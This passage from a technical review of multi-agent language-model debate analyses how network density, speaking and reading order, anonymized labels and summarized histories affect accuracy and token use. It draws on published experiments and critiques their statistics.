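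Some papers use "chain" and "tree" for one-way arrangements. In one version of the chain, agents answer in turn and each reads all the earlier answers, so six agents read 15 messages in total and the density is 0.5.

### Good arguments and errors travel along the same links

The full network shows a correct minority argument to more agents than the ring does, but each of them also reads more messages that contradict it. Suppose one of six agents has the right answer and the other five share a mistake. In the first exchange on the full network, each of the five reads the correct argument and four messages that repeat the mistake. In the ring, the correct agent's two neighbours each read one right message and one wrong one, and the other three agents read only wrong messages.

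Suppose one of six agents is wrong. In the full network, each of the five correct agents reads the error alongside four correct messages. In the ring, only two agents read the error, but each reads just one correct message alongside it.

Whether extra links between agents help depends on how the agents weigh the messages they read. If they judge arguments on their merits, extra links should help, because more agents see the best argument. If they mostly follow the majority, extra links help when most agents are right and hurt when most are wrong.

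### The first systematic test of density

In *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) varied only density. Six copies of one model followed the standard procedure of Du and colleagues, a different team. Each agent read the messages of all five other agents, or of four, three or two of them, giving densities of 1, 4/5, 3/5 and 2/5.

| Task and model | Vote without exchange | D = 1 | D = 4/5 | D = 3/5 | D = 2/5 (ring) |
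|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 64.0% | 67.5% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.5% | 86.5% | 84.5% |
| MathVista, GPT-4o | 53.0% | 58.2% | 57.8% | 55.4% | 59.4% |
| Helpfulness, GPT-3.5 | 57.0% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 57.0% | 59.0% |
| Helpfulness, Mistral 7B | 62.6% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 64.6% | 66.6% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 68.5% |
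| Harmlessness, Mistral 7B | 60.0% | 60.7% | 62.2% | 60.4% | 61.7% |

The MATH questions all come from one subset, linear equations in one unknown. MathVista combines mathematics with images. In the last four rows, agents pick the more helpful or less harmful of two dialogues, so guessing would score 50%. The GPT models answered 100 questions per task, and Mistral answered 500.

A ring delivers 60% fewer messages than the full network. It cut input tokens by 41.5% on MATH, by 43.6% on GSM8K, and by between 50% and 53.5% on the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks. Input tokens fell by less than messages because every prompt still contains the question and the instructions.

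The accuracy differences are harder to interpret. On MATH, accuracy was highest at a density of 4/5 and lowest at 3/5, but on GSM8K it was highest at 3/5 and lowest at 4/5. With 100 questions, a score of 64% has a standard error of about 4.8 points from the choice of questions alone. The published margins for the MATH debates are 1.4 to 2.3 points, too small to include that uncertainty.

Li and colleagues made their comparison more sensitive by fixing the first answers. They had noticed that most of the variation between runs came from round 1, so they generated one set of independent answers and started every network from it. No network could then do better because of a luckier start, so smaller differences between networks became meaningful. But the results depend on that one set of answers, and a second set, with the mistakes distributed differently among the agents, could produce a different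 ranking.

The ring matched or beat the full network in all seven rows, by one point on average. If sparsity itself raised accuracy, a density of 3/5 should also have beaten the full network, but it averaged 0.6 points lower. The safest conclusion is that removing 60% of the messages did no visible harm and saved a lot of input, but the evidence that it improved accuracy is weak.

Two smaller tests on GSM8K with GPT-3.5 support this. With four agents, the full network scored 81.7%, the ring 82.7%, and a vote without exchange 81.0%. Li and colleagues also tried random networks of six agents, in which an agent saw each message with a probability equal to the density. These scored 84.5%, 83.5% and 84.0% at densities of 4/5, 3/5 and 2/5, and the full network scored 84.5%. At 3/5, the fixed network had scored three points more than the random one, which again suggests that gaps of this size are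 mostly noise.

To find out why sparse networks might do well, Li and colleagues gave a single agent between two and five prepared solutions and varied the share that were correct. They ran this 100 times on each of three GSM8K questions. Reading more solutions made a correct answer more likely when most of them were right, and much less likely when most were wrong. We would expect this result if agents followed the majority of the messages, but three questions are too few to show how common it is.

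Li and colleagues also found that agents almost never changed their answers once all six agreed, and that agents in sparse networks took longer to agree. They interpret the delay as allowing deeper discussion, but it could equally mean that correct answers take longer to spread.

### Where to put the stronger model

In the full network and the ring, every position is equivalent. In a star, the central agent exchanges messages with every other agent, so it matters which model is placed there. Li and colleagues built a star from one GPT-3.5 agent and five Mistral 7B agents and tested it on the harmlessness task, where GPT-3.5 was the stronger model. A vote without any exchange of messages scored 64.0%. The debate scored 67.0% with GPT-3.5 at the centre and 65.8% with it at the edge.

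GPT-3.5's answer reached all the other agents in one exchange when GPT-3.5 was at the centre, but it took two from the edge, and a weaker agent had to pass it on. It therefore makes sense that accuracy was higher with GPT-3.5 at the centre, but the difference of 1.2 points is about one question in 100. Li and colleagues also averaged accuracy over the debate rounds, which favours the faster arrangement even if both reach the same final accuracy. GPT-3.5 alone scored 66.0% on this task, so the five weaker agents added little or nothing.

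Which model is stronger also depends on the task. On helpfulness, single Mistral agents scored 60.8% and single GPT-3.5 agents 56.5%, so Mistral would be the central agent under the same rule. A central agent that is no better than the rest may hurt results, as in Choi and colleagues' centralized debates, which scored well below a plain vote.

### Does it matter which links remain?

If a ring does about as well as a full network, a better choice of links might do better than both. Several research teams have trained programs to make that choice. AgentPrune (2025) gives every possible link a probability, adjusts it according to how well the models perform together, and removes low-value links. G-Designer (2025) uses a neural network to propose a different network for each task.

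Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, compared a learned network of this kind with much simpler rules. Each debate had eight copies of GPT-4o-mini, and each copy read messages from two others per exchange. Each exchange therefore used 16 messages instead of the 56 in a full network (a density of 0.29). Full-length debates ran for 13 exchanges. The tests covered GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, the difficult Diamond subset of GPQA, and two school science question sets, ARC-Challenge and ScienceQA.

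| How each agent gets its two peers, and when the debate stops | Average accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ring: the same two neighbours throughout | 76.3% | 57,300 |
| Small-world: one fixed neighbour and one distant agent, redrawn each time | 77.1% | 57,500 |
| Random: two different agents, redrawn each time | 76.9% | 57,400 |
| A preset switch between rules after round 5 | 75.7% | 57,400 |
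| Random switches between rules | 75.9% | 57,500 |
| Rule chosen by how uncertain the group is | 76.5% | 57,300 |
| Learned links, adapted from AgentPrune | 76.3% | 57,600 |
| Random, stopped after two exchanges | 77.3% | 12,400 |
| Random, stopped once the majority answer is stable | 76.1% | 13,800 |
| Random, stopped once the majority is stable and uncertainty is low | 77.2% | 18,600 |
| Rule chosen by uncertainty, with the same stopping condition | 76.8% | 18,800 |

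The seven full-length methods scored within 1.4 points of one another. The learned network, which needed separate questions for training, scored the same as the ring. It had the highest score on MMLU-Pro, at 66.7%, but one of the lowest on GPQA, at 40.0%.

Differences between rules are hard to detect in debates this long. In a ring of eight, a claim can reach everyone in four exchanges, so 13 exchanges are plenty for even the slowest network. A network that spreads claims faster would be most likely to show an advantage in a short debate, but Wang and colleagues shortened the debates only for the random and uncertainty-guided networks.

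The uncertainty-guided rule also had little opportunity to differ from the ring. It scores the group's uncertainty as

$$U = \frac{h + c}{2},$$

where $c$ is the share of agents that have just changed their answers and $h$ is the entropy of the current answers, scaled to run from 0 if they all agree to 1 if they all differ. The rule uses the ring when $U$ is below 1/3, the small-world network in the middle, and random links above 2/3. If eight agents split four against four and none of them has changed, $h$ is 1/3 and $U$ is only 1/6, so an evenly divided group stays in the ring. On a question with four options, $h$ can't exceed 2/3, so random links require more than two thirds of the agents to change their answers at once. A score close to the ring's is what one would expect.

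The samples are too small to rank methods this close together. Wang and colleagues say they ran each test five times, but most of their figures fit three runs of 50 questions. For example, scores of 90%, 90% and 92% would give their mean of 90.67% and deviation of 1.15. If each benchmark had 50 questions, the choice of questions alone would give the average a standard error of about 2.3 points. Results also differed by more than that between two sets of runs with the same model and settings. The random network scored 43.3% on GPQA after two exchanges in one set and 48.7% in the other.

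### Two exchanges against thirteen

Stopping early had a much clearer effect on token use. After two exchanges, the random network had produced 24 answers per question, compared with 112 in the full-length debate. It used 22% as many tokens and scored 77.3%, compared with 76.9% for the full-length debate. Wang and colleagues also stopped their long debates at different points and found that accuracy was close to its peak after one to four exchanges. The adaptive stopping rules used more tokens than stopping at a fixed point and were no more accurate.

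They repeated the comparison with three newer models on three of the benchmarks. Here the short-debate results are taken from the long debates after two exchanges, so the debates in both columns start from the same answers.

| Model | Ring, 13 exchanges | Random, 13 exchanges | Random, 2 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.0% | 74.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
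| GPT-4.1 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.9% | 79.3% | 82.0% |

These are averages over ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and GPQA. GPT-4.1 was the exception because of GSM8K, where it scored 91.3% after two exchanges and 96.0% after thirteen. The difference is only two or three questions if the test set had 50, but Wang and colleagues treat it as a real benefit of longer debate. GPT-4.1's short debates on GSM8K still used less than a quarter of the tokens that its long ones did.

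GPT-5.6 Luna lost four points on GPQA and more than three on ARC-Challenge between the second exchange and the last. Its scores are strangely low for the newest of the four models. In the long debates it scored 84.7% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o-mini, so the settings or the way the program read its answers may have lowered its scores.

The result tables show that several sparse networks perform alike and that most of a long debate is wasted. They don't show that a sparse debate is worth running, because they include neither a fully connected network nor a vote over the round 1 answers. The vote would have needed only eight answers per question, a third of the number the short debate produced.

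### Five networks with a mixed group

In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of network and a vote-only baseline. Their 20 agents combined four open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4) with five prompt styles, such as reasoning step by step or recalling similar problems. The accuracy figures come from about 500 test questions in five benchmarks, with each question run three times.

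| Network | How it works | Accuracy | Added correlation between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | independent answers | 62.4% | baseline |
| Full | one exchange in which everyone reads everyone | 65.0% | +0.12 |
| Chain | agents answer in turn, each reading all earlier answers | 63.8% | +0.18 |
| Star | one agent reads all the others, who read nothing | 63.0% | +0.01 |
| Tree | answers pass upwards from eight agents to four, two and one | 61.8% | +0.07 |

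In every case, the group's answer was the most common answer among all its agents, which limits the effect the star and tree can have. The star's central agent has read every other agent's messages but has only one vote, so the result is unsurprisingly close to that of independent voting. In the tree, more than half of the votes come from agents at the bottom, which have read no other agent's messages.

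Here, unlike in Li and colleagues' tests, the densest network scored highest. Its lead over independent voting came mainly from MMLU-Pro (46.9% against 41.5%), TruthfulQA (23.7% against 20.0%) and a set of hard reasoning tasks (76.0% against 72.5%). Both scored 94.7% on GSM8K. The full network also produced twice as many answers as independent voting, so part of its lead may come from the extra computation. Mixed groups may also gain more from reading each other's answers, since one model may have information that another lacks.

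Huang and colleagues tracked how often individual agents switched between right and wrong answers. On GSM8K, 54.7% of agents that were wrong on their own became right in the full network, and only 5.9% of those that were right became wrong. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, 11.1% of wrong agents became right and 25.6% of right agents became wrong. Average accuracy still rose by 3.2 points because only about a fifth of the agents were right initially.

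These rates overstate the effect of the messages. In the star, all agents but one read nothing, yet 23.1% of the agents that had been right on TruthfulQA were wrong in the star run. Almost all of that must be randomness between two runs of the same agent, which probably accounts for a good deal of the other networks' figures too. Against that background rate, the full network made few correct agents worse on TruthfulQA, while the chain, at 31.7%, made noticeably more of them worse. On GSM8K, the star's agents improved in 24.9% of cases, so about 30 points of the full network's 54.7% could be an effect of reading messages.

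The last column of the table shows how communication weakens a vote by making agents more likely to be right or wrong together. The correlation between two agents of different models was about 0.35 even when they worked alone, and it rose to 0.47 in the full network and 0.53 in the chain. By the formula that Nguyen and colleagues use, 20 votes with a correlation of 0.35 are equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and 20 votes with a correlation of 0.53 are equivalent to 1.8. Communication can therefore make individual agents more accurate and still add little to the group's accuracy.

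The network also affects how well agreement predicts a correct answer. In the chain, many agents often agreed on the same wrong answer on TruthfulQA, so a large majority was a poor sign that the answer was right. Huang and colleagues trained a program to estimate how likely each group answer was to be correct, based on the network and the pattern of answers. Using these estimates to choose among the five networks for each question gave 67.2% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the best fixed choice for each benchmark, but this method requires running all five networks first.

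### A model of how an error spreads

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) uses ideas from epidemiology to calculate when a network has too few or too many links. Its model has one requirement for accuracy and another for containing errors.

Suppose each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of its $k$ neighbours, with ties broken at random. If the answers are independent and each is right with probability above one half, adding neighbours never lowers the vote's accuracy, but an even number of votes is only as accurate as one vote fewer. For example, if each answer is right with probability 0.6, an agent in a six-agent ring combines three answers and is right with probability 0.65. In the full network, it combines six answers, which are as accurate as five, and is right with probability 0.68.

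For containing errors, Niu and colleagues follow one false claim. An agent may read it, adopt it and repeat it until something corrects the agent. Write $q$ for the probability that an agent exposed to the claim adopts it, and $\tau$ for the amount of exposure that one link provides before the correction. If every agent has $k$ neighbours, one mistaken agent misleads on average

$$R = q\,\tau\,k$$

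others. When $R$ is above 1, the error multiplies at first, and when it is below 1, the error tends to die out. The usable networks are therefore those with enough neighbours for a reliable majority but fewer than $1/(q\tau)$.

Their worked example has 32 agents that are each right with probability 0.65, a target of 90% accuracy, and $\tau = 0.12$. The target requires at least 16 neighbours. If one exposed agent in three adopts the claim, the upper limit is 25, so 16 to 24 neighbours meets both requirements. If two in three adopt it, the limit falls to 12.5 and no network can meet both.

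When agents have different numbers of neighbours, the largest eigenvalue of the table of links replaces $k$. With six agents, it is 5 for the full network, 2 for the ring and about 2.24 for the star. An error multiplies more easily in the star than in the ring, even though the star has fewer links, because the centre can repeat the error to five agents at once. Density alone therefore does not measure this risk either.

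The accuracy half of the model depends on independent answers, which copies of one language model do not provide. If the answers had a correlation of 0.25, a group of any size would be worth at most four independent votes. Accuracy in the worked example would then reach about 72% at most, so no network could reach the 90% target.

The other half assumes that each new link adds as much exposure as the last. Niu and colleagues show that $R$ no longer depends on density if each sender instead divides a fixed amount of influence among its readers. A debate lies somewhere between these cases. Every reader gets the sender's full message, but an agent that reads five messages may give each one less weight than an agent that reads two.

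Niu and colleagues tested the prediction with six copies of grok-4.3 on 36 invented two-choice tasks, in which one agent started with a false claim. The average number of other agents that adopted it directly rose from 0.67 when each agent had two neighbours to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. One third of exposed neighbours adopted the claim in every network. In this test, receiving more messages did not make agents less likely to adopt the false claim, so each new link added to the risk. On 12 of the tasks, the researchers let the claim spread until it stopped. It reached 20% of the other agents in the ring, where each agent had two neighbours, and 33% in both denser networks.

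The position of the first error can matter more than the number of links. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false statement in two star-shaped systems, in which a manager hands out work to other agents. When the statement started with the manager, every agent adopted it. When it started with a worker, it reached 9.7% of the agents in one system and 15.9% in the other. These systems divide up a job, so workers have more reason to trust the manager than debating agents have to trust a peer. Still, the result shows the risk in Li and colleagues' advice to put the strongest model at the centre, because its mistakes travel fastest from there, just as its correct answers do.

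### When a network of pairs leaves something out

All of these networks represent a debate as a list of who reads whom. *Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (Gu, Cao and Zhu, 2026) constructs a case in which that list stays the same but the outcome changes.

In one experiment, six agents were given fixed opinions on a motion, such as whether to subsidize space exploration. They met in small groups, where they read the arguments of everyone present and then reported how far they supported the motion. In the basic schedule, every meeting had three members. Every possible trio of the first five agents met twice, for 20 meetings. Each pair belongs to three of these trios, so it met six times.

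Gu and colleagues then replaced those 20 meetings with six meetings of all five agents. Each pair still met six times, so a network weighted by the number of contacts would look the same. For comparison, they also kept meetings of three but changed which agents met together, without changing any pair's total.

Across six small open models and 14 motions, the larger meetings changed the group's average support by 4.4 percentage points and the reshuffled trios changed it by 2.6 (both root-mean-square, so rises and falls do not cancel). The larger meetings had the greater effect in all six models. They also moved support an average of 1.7 points towards the side that most of the five agents had started on. Reshuffling the trios moved support in no consistent direction.

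An invented example shows how meeting size can do this. An undecided agent has four peers, three in favour and one against. Suppose it averages the arguments it reads, scoring each one in favour as +4 and each one against as −4, and a logistic curve converts the average into a probability of support. In a meeting of five, it reads all four arguments, so the average is +2 and the probability is 0.88. In meetings of three, it reads two arguments at a time. Half of the possible pairs are both in favour, which gives an average of +4 and a probability of 0.98, and half are split, which gives an average of 0 and a probability of 0.5. The mean probability is 0.74. Across the pairs, the agent reads each peer equally often and the average score is still +2, but the curve flattens near certainty, so the one-sided meetings raise the probability by less than the divided ones lower it.

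A rule of this type, fitted on separate data and applied meeting by meeting, predicted only 0.65 of the 1.7 points that Gu and colleagues found. It worked well for two of the models and poorly for the others. They also found that influence grows slowly with the number of peers. They estimate that four peers together have only 1.16 to 1.28 times the influence of two.

The experiment measured opinions after one reading, not the accuracy of a debate, and when meetings were larger, there were also fewer of them. But the same choice arises whenever an agent is to read messages from two peers. It can read both in one prompt, or one in each of two exchanges. Either way, it has read the same peers, so a full description of a debate also needs to include which messages each agent reads together.

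## Speaking order and what each message contains

The communication network specifies whose messages each agent reads, but not when. Agents can all answer at once or take turns, and this choice determines which answers are independent.

### Simultaneous and sequential turns

The standard procedure uses simultaneous turns. In a sequential round, later speakers also read what earlier speakers have just written. If agents speak in the order 1 to $N$ and everyone reads everyone, the update step becomes

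$$x_i^{(t)} = F_i\left(q,\; h_i^{(t-1)},\; \{x_j^{(t)} : j<i\} \cup \{x_j^{(t-1)} : j>i\}\right).$$

Agents therefore answer with unequal information. With three agents, each has received this many messages from its peers before it answers:

| | First speaker | Second speaker | Third speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, first round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simultaneous, second round | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sequential, first round | 0 | 1 | 2 |
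| Sequential, second round | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In a sequential debate, only the first speaker's first answer is independent. With three agents, two have already read someone else's answer before the first-round vote, so that vote is not a vote-only baseline. Sequential debates also take longer, since agents that answer simultaneously can run in parallel. Later speakers see good arguments within the same round, but they also see mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested a single sequential round as a one-way chain, and it made agents' answers more alike than any of their other networks did.

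Many papers take their terms from ChatEval, a 2023 system by Chan and colleagues in which language models debate the quality of a text. It has three schemes. Agents take turns in "one-by-one" and respond at the same time in "simultaneous-talk". "Simultaneous-talk-with-summarizer" adds a separate model that summarizes the messages after each round and sends the summary to every agent.

### When the strongest model speaks last

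*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) measured how speaking order affects groups whose members differ in ability. Each of the ten groups had one strong agent, either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, and two copies of one of five weaker models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout. The agents took turns for four rounds, and a majority vote over their last answers decided the result. The strong agent spoke either before or after both weak agents, with the same models, questions and prompts in each case.

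Xu and colleagues measured influence on questions where the strong and weak models gave different answers when answering alone, and the debate then settled on one of those two answers. They defined the strong agent's influence as the share of these debates that ended on its answer.

| Benchmark (questions) | Influence of the strong agent: first / last | Group accuracy: strong agent first / last |
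|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (200) | 82.2 / 63.1% | 75.0 / 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (198) | 74.7 / 53.6% | 60.7 / 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA (200) | 81.1 / 45.2% | 54.0 / 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT (200) | 81.4 / 73.3% | 85.5 / 84.0% |
| Average | 79.8 / 58.8% | 68.8 / 66.4% |

SuperGPQA contains graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, and AQuA-RAT contains algebra problems from entrance exams. The strong agent had more influence when it spoke first in all 40 combinations of group and benchmark. Accuracy was higher with the strong agent first in 30 combinations, lower in eight and equal in two. SuperGPQA accounts for half of the average difference in accuracy. The ten groups answered the same questions and shared two strong models, so the 40 results are not independent.

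Both orders beat a single answer from the strong model, which averaged 62.3%. But each debate used 12 answers, and Xu and colleagues did not compare debate with a vote over several answers from the strong model.

The two speaking orders differ only at the start and end of the debate. If we remove the first two answers from a weak-weak-strong debate, the rest runs strong, weak, weak, strong and so on, as in a strong-weak-weak debate. In both orders, the same weak agent always speaks right after the strong one. The 21-point gap in influence must therefore come from who opens the debate or who speaks last before the vote.

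One example suggests that the opening messages matter. The question was how engineers choose the profile of a key, the metal piece that locks a wheel to a shaft. Gemini 2.5 Flash, working alone, correctly answered that they use the diameter of the shaft. When it spoke after two weak agents that had chosen the thickness of the key, it agreed with them, and no agent proposed the correct answer during the debate.

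Xu and colleagues then told the strong agent to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to change its answer only if it saw strong evidence. On the same question, the strong agent now kept the correct answer, and both weak agents adopted it in the next round. Across all the debates in which the strong agent spoke last, this instruction raised the strong agent's influence from 58.8% to 68.4% and the group's accuracy from 66.4% to 68.1%. The group was then nearly as accurate as when the strong agent spoke first.

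A simpler remedy would be to collect an independent answer from every agent before the first turn. This would keep the strong agent's answer in the debate and separate the effect of losing that answer from the effect of speaking position. The prompts may also have made agents more likely to follow earlier speakers, because the instructions were to explain answers very briefly, which left later speakers with little more than an answer to go on.

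### Where the correct answer stands in the prompt

Simultaneous debate removes the speaking order but leaves a reading order, because a program must still list the other agents' messages in some sequence. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) varied this sequence. Ten copies of one model answered independently, then had one exchange in which each read all the others' solutions. Under the paper's "Truth Last" rule, the program used the answer key to move all correct solutions to the end of the list, without changing the wording of the solutions or instructions.

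They tested nine models on logical deduction (working out the order of objects from clues), geometric shapes (identifying a shape from a text description) and 500 MATH problems. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Vote without exchange | Standard debate | Truth Last | Most common answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logical deduction | 54.0% | 41.2% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logical deduction | 60.2% | 70.4% | 81.8% | 72.0% |
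| GPT-4o-mini, logical deduction | 82.4% | 87.2% | 90.4% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, logical deduction | 86.8% | 76.0% | 89.6% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, geometric shapes | 74.0% | 65.2% | 89.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen-plus, logical deduction | 92.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.4% |

Across all models and tasks, Truth Last improved on the standard debate by between 0 and 24.4 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives the maximum as 22%. These scores are not achievable in practice because the rule requires knowing the correct answer, but they show how strongly message order can affect the agents.

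Wrong answers also benefit from being shown last. For three logical deduction questions, Zhang and colleagues collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions written by Qwen2.5-7B and showed them to the model in different orders. Each percentage below is the share of 50 updated answers that were correct.

| Question | 40 right, then 40 wrong | 40 wrong, then 40 right |
|---|---|---|
| Ages of seven vehicles | 0% | 94% |
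| Prices of seven fruits | 4% | 100% |
| Positions of seven books | 2% | 78% |

Half of the solutions in each column were right, so a model that only counted answers would have scored the same in both. Five to ten wrong solutions after 40 right ones were enough to cut accuracy to about half.

Accuracy also rose and fell with the latest solution in a small test that alternated right and wrong ones. On the vehicle question, accuracy was 100% after one right solution, 6% after a wrong one followed, 94% after another right one and 4% after another wrong one. The effect was weaker on the fruit question, where the same four steps gave 96%, 78%, 100% and 60%.

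### Why the two findings do not conflict

Xu and colleagues found an advantage in speaking first, while Zhang and colleagues found one in being read last. Zhang and colleagues reordered finished messages, so the order could not change what the messages contained. Xu and colleagues changed when a model spoke, which affected what it wrote. A strong model that speaks last may already have given up its correct answer, and its error would then appear in the position that Zhang and colleagues found most persuasive.

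Truth Last therefore does not establish that the strongest model should be put last. Both results are compatible with having every agent first answer independently and then listing the strong model's message last in the other agents' prompts, but neither experiment tested this arrangement.

Since the correct answer is unknown in real use, Zhang and colleagues replace it with a consistency score. If $y_i$ is agent $i$'s current answer, its score is

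$$C_i = \sum_{k\neq i} \Pr(y_i = y_k).$$

Once the answers are known, each probability is 1 or 0, so the score is the number of other agents that gave the same answer. Suppose five of ten agents answer A, three answer B and two answer C. Their scores are 4, 2 and 1, and the program lists the C solutions first and the A solutions last. If A is correct, this order resembles Truth Last. If B is correct, the majority's wrong answer has the most supporters and also gets the favoured last place.

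The score recovers only part of Truth Last's gain because it contains no information that a majority vote lacks, so it cannot identify a correct minority. It improved on the standard debate by at most 9.6 points, and in five combinations of model and task it did worse than a vote taken without any exchange of messages.

Over 20 repeated runs, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between a fixed message order and a random one. Shuffling would still be useful in a group of different models, where a fixed order would put the same model last on every question.

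### Removing the names

In the standard procedure, each agent's input shows which earlier answer is its own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether this affects the agent's next answer in *When Identity Skews Debate*. Five copies of one model answered simultaneously, and each then received one other copy's answer. The ordinary prompt labelled one solution as the agent's own latest opinion and the other as another agent's. The anonymized prompt called them "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2". Both prompts were tested with the same model, questions and number of solutions.

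Copies of one model are equally likely to be on either side of a disagreement. An agent that ignored authorship should therefore adopt its peer's answer about as often as it keeps its own. The table shows how often agents did each after a disagreement on MMLU's professional medicine questions. In the remaining cases, they gave a third answer.

| Model | With labels: adopts peer's / keeps own | Without labels: adopts peer's / keeps own |
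|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 54.3 / 39.2% | 39.2 / 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4 / 48.6% | 40.8 / 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9 / 27.4% | 49.8 / 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0 / 19.2% | 51.2 / 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8 / 38.2% | 50.9 / 47.3% |

The labels shifted agents towards their peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks. In the other two, both with Mistral-7B, the labels made agents favour their own answer. Choi and colleagues also found that the distortion can grow with more peers and more rounds.

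They explain the effect by extending the model from their work on debate and voting, in which an agent adds one to an answer's count each time it reads that answer. The agent now adds $w_{\text{own}}$ for its own answer and $w_{\text{peer}}$ for its peer's. If its counts for these two answers were $a_{\text{own}}$ and $a_{\text{peer}}$, and all its counts now add up to $s$, the probability of adopting the peer's answer minus the probability of keeping its own is

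$$\frac{(a_{\text{peer}}-a_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}}-w_{\text{own}})}{s}.$$

The first bracket reflects what the agent already believed and averages zero for copies of one model. The second reflects only the labels and is zero if anonymization makes the two weights equal.

Deferring to a peer can help or hurt. Choi and colleagues call it subversion when an agent switches from a right answer to a wrong one after reading a peer's wrong answer, and correction when an agent switches from a wrong answer to a right one after reading a peer's right answer. Correction here refers to a single agent, not the majority. For Qwen2.5-32B on professional medicine, removing the labels reduced subversion by 64.3% and correction by 14.9%.

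These are relative reductions, so their effect on accuracy depends on the starting rates. If we assume that every disagreement was between a right answer and a wrong one, we can roughly estimate from the figures for Qwen2.5-32B that subversion fell from about 68% to 24%, and correction from about 92% to 78%. Of every 100 agents that disagreed with their peer, about 62 would end up right with labels and 77 without them. The effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller, because many agents agree with their peer from the start.

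This kind of deference appeared in a medical question about an infant's diarrhoea. One copy of Llama3.1-8B correctly attributed it to a temporary lack of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer also blamed milk sugar but chose the option for fructose intolerance. The first agent kept its correct answer without labels. With labels, it repeated its own correct argument, mentioned the other agent's opinion and switched to the wrong option.

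The anonymized results also suggest that agents do not always favour the last message they read. In the published examples, the agent's own solution comes before its peer's, with or without labels, so agents that strongly favoured the last message should still have preferred the peer's answer once the labels were gone. When the two answers differed on professional medicine, Qwen2.5-7B instead split almost evenly between its own and its peer's, although it followed the last solutions closely in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The strength of the reading-order effect probably depends on the task, the prompt and the number of messages.

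Agents could also share their reasoning but withhold their final answers, which would make it harder for other agents to count votes. This suits medical questions better than arithmetic problems, where the last line of the working usually states the answer. It would also make it harder for other agents to notice an error like the one in the lactase example, where the peer's choice did not match its argument.

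### Full transcripts, summaries and shorter memories

Many debates give agents every message from every earlier round. If $K$ agents debate for $R$ rounds and an average solution takes $L$ tokens, the agents together read

$$\frac{K^2LR(R-1)}{2}$$

tokens of debate history, including their own earlier solutions. This formula comes from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*. For three agents and four exchanges (five rounds), it gives $90L$.

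Wu and colleagues compared passing on this history as the full text, as a summary written after each round, and as an image of the text that a separate encoder compressed into a small number of tokens. They tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, always with three agents and four exchanges. The accuracy figures below are averages over the four models.

| Form of the history | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | Input tokens per question |
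|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 75.7% | 45.4% | 31.0% | 62,000 to 75,000 |
| Summary | 77.3% | 46.7% | 32.2% | 19,000 to 22,000 |
| Compressed image | 78.6% | 47.9% | 32.6% | 4,500 to 4,900 |

Summaries scored higher than full text in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.3 to 2.6 points. They cut input tokens by about 70% but made the debates about 6% slower, because a model had to write the summaries.

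The accuracy gain from summaries may be due more to the limited context window than to the quality of the summaries. At least in the GSM8K debates with Qwen, summaries were compared with an incomplete transcript, because the full text no longer fitted into the model's context window by the last round and the program cut part of it off. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that the difference would shrink with a larger window.

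Some of the figures are also doubtful. Wu and colleagues report 46.8% accuracy on MATH in their main results but 76.3% in a test of image sizes, for the same model, image size and number of rounds. InternVL-8B, the weakest of the four models, scored below chance (25%) on GPQA with each of the three forms of history. The token savings are much better established than the gains in accuracy.

Passing on only the previous round also shortens the history, without requiring a summary. By the same formula, three agents would then read $K^2L(R-1) = 36L$ tokens over four exchanges, 60% less than with full histories. However, a correct argument disappears if the agent that made it abandons it and no other agent repeats it. Wu and colleagues did not test this option, so their results do not show whether summaries are worth the extra step.

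A summarizer also has to decide how to report disagreement. Suppose two agents answer 39 and a third answers 45 because it multiplied 6 by 7 incorrectly. A summary that gives only the majority answer is the shortest, and here it would do no harm. But if only the third agent had multiplied correctly, the same summary would remove the only argument that could lead the others to correct their answers. Reporting both answers and the step where they diverge takes a few more words, but it lets every agent check the multiplication.

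## How accuracy changes from round to round

Debate can turn a group's wrong majority into a right one (a correction) or a right majority into a wrong one (a collapse). If every question has a majority both before and after the debate, accuracy changes by the number of corrections minus the number of collapses, divided by the number of questions. An unchanged score can therefore result from few corrections and collapses, or from many that cancelled out.

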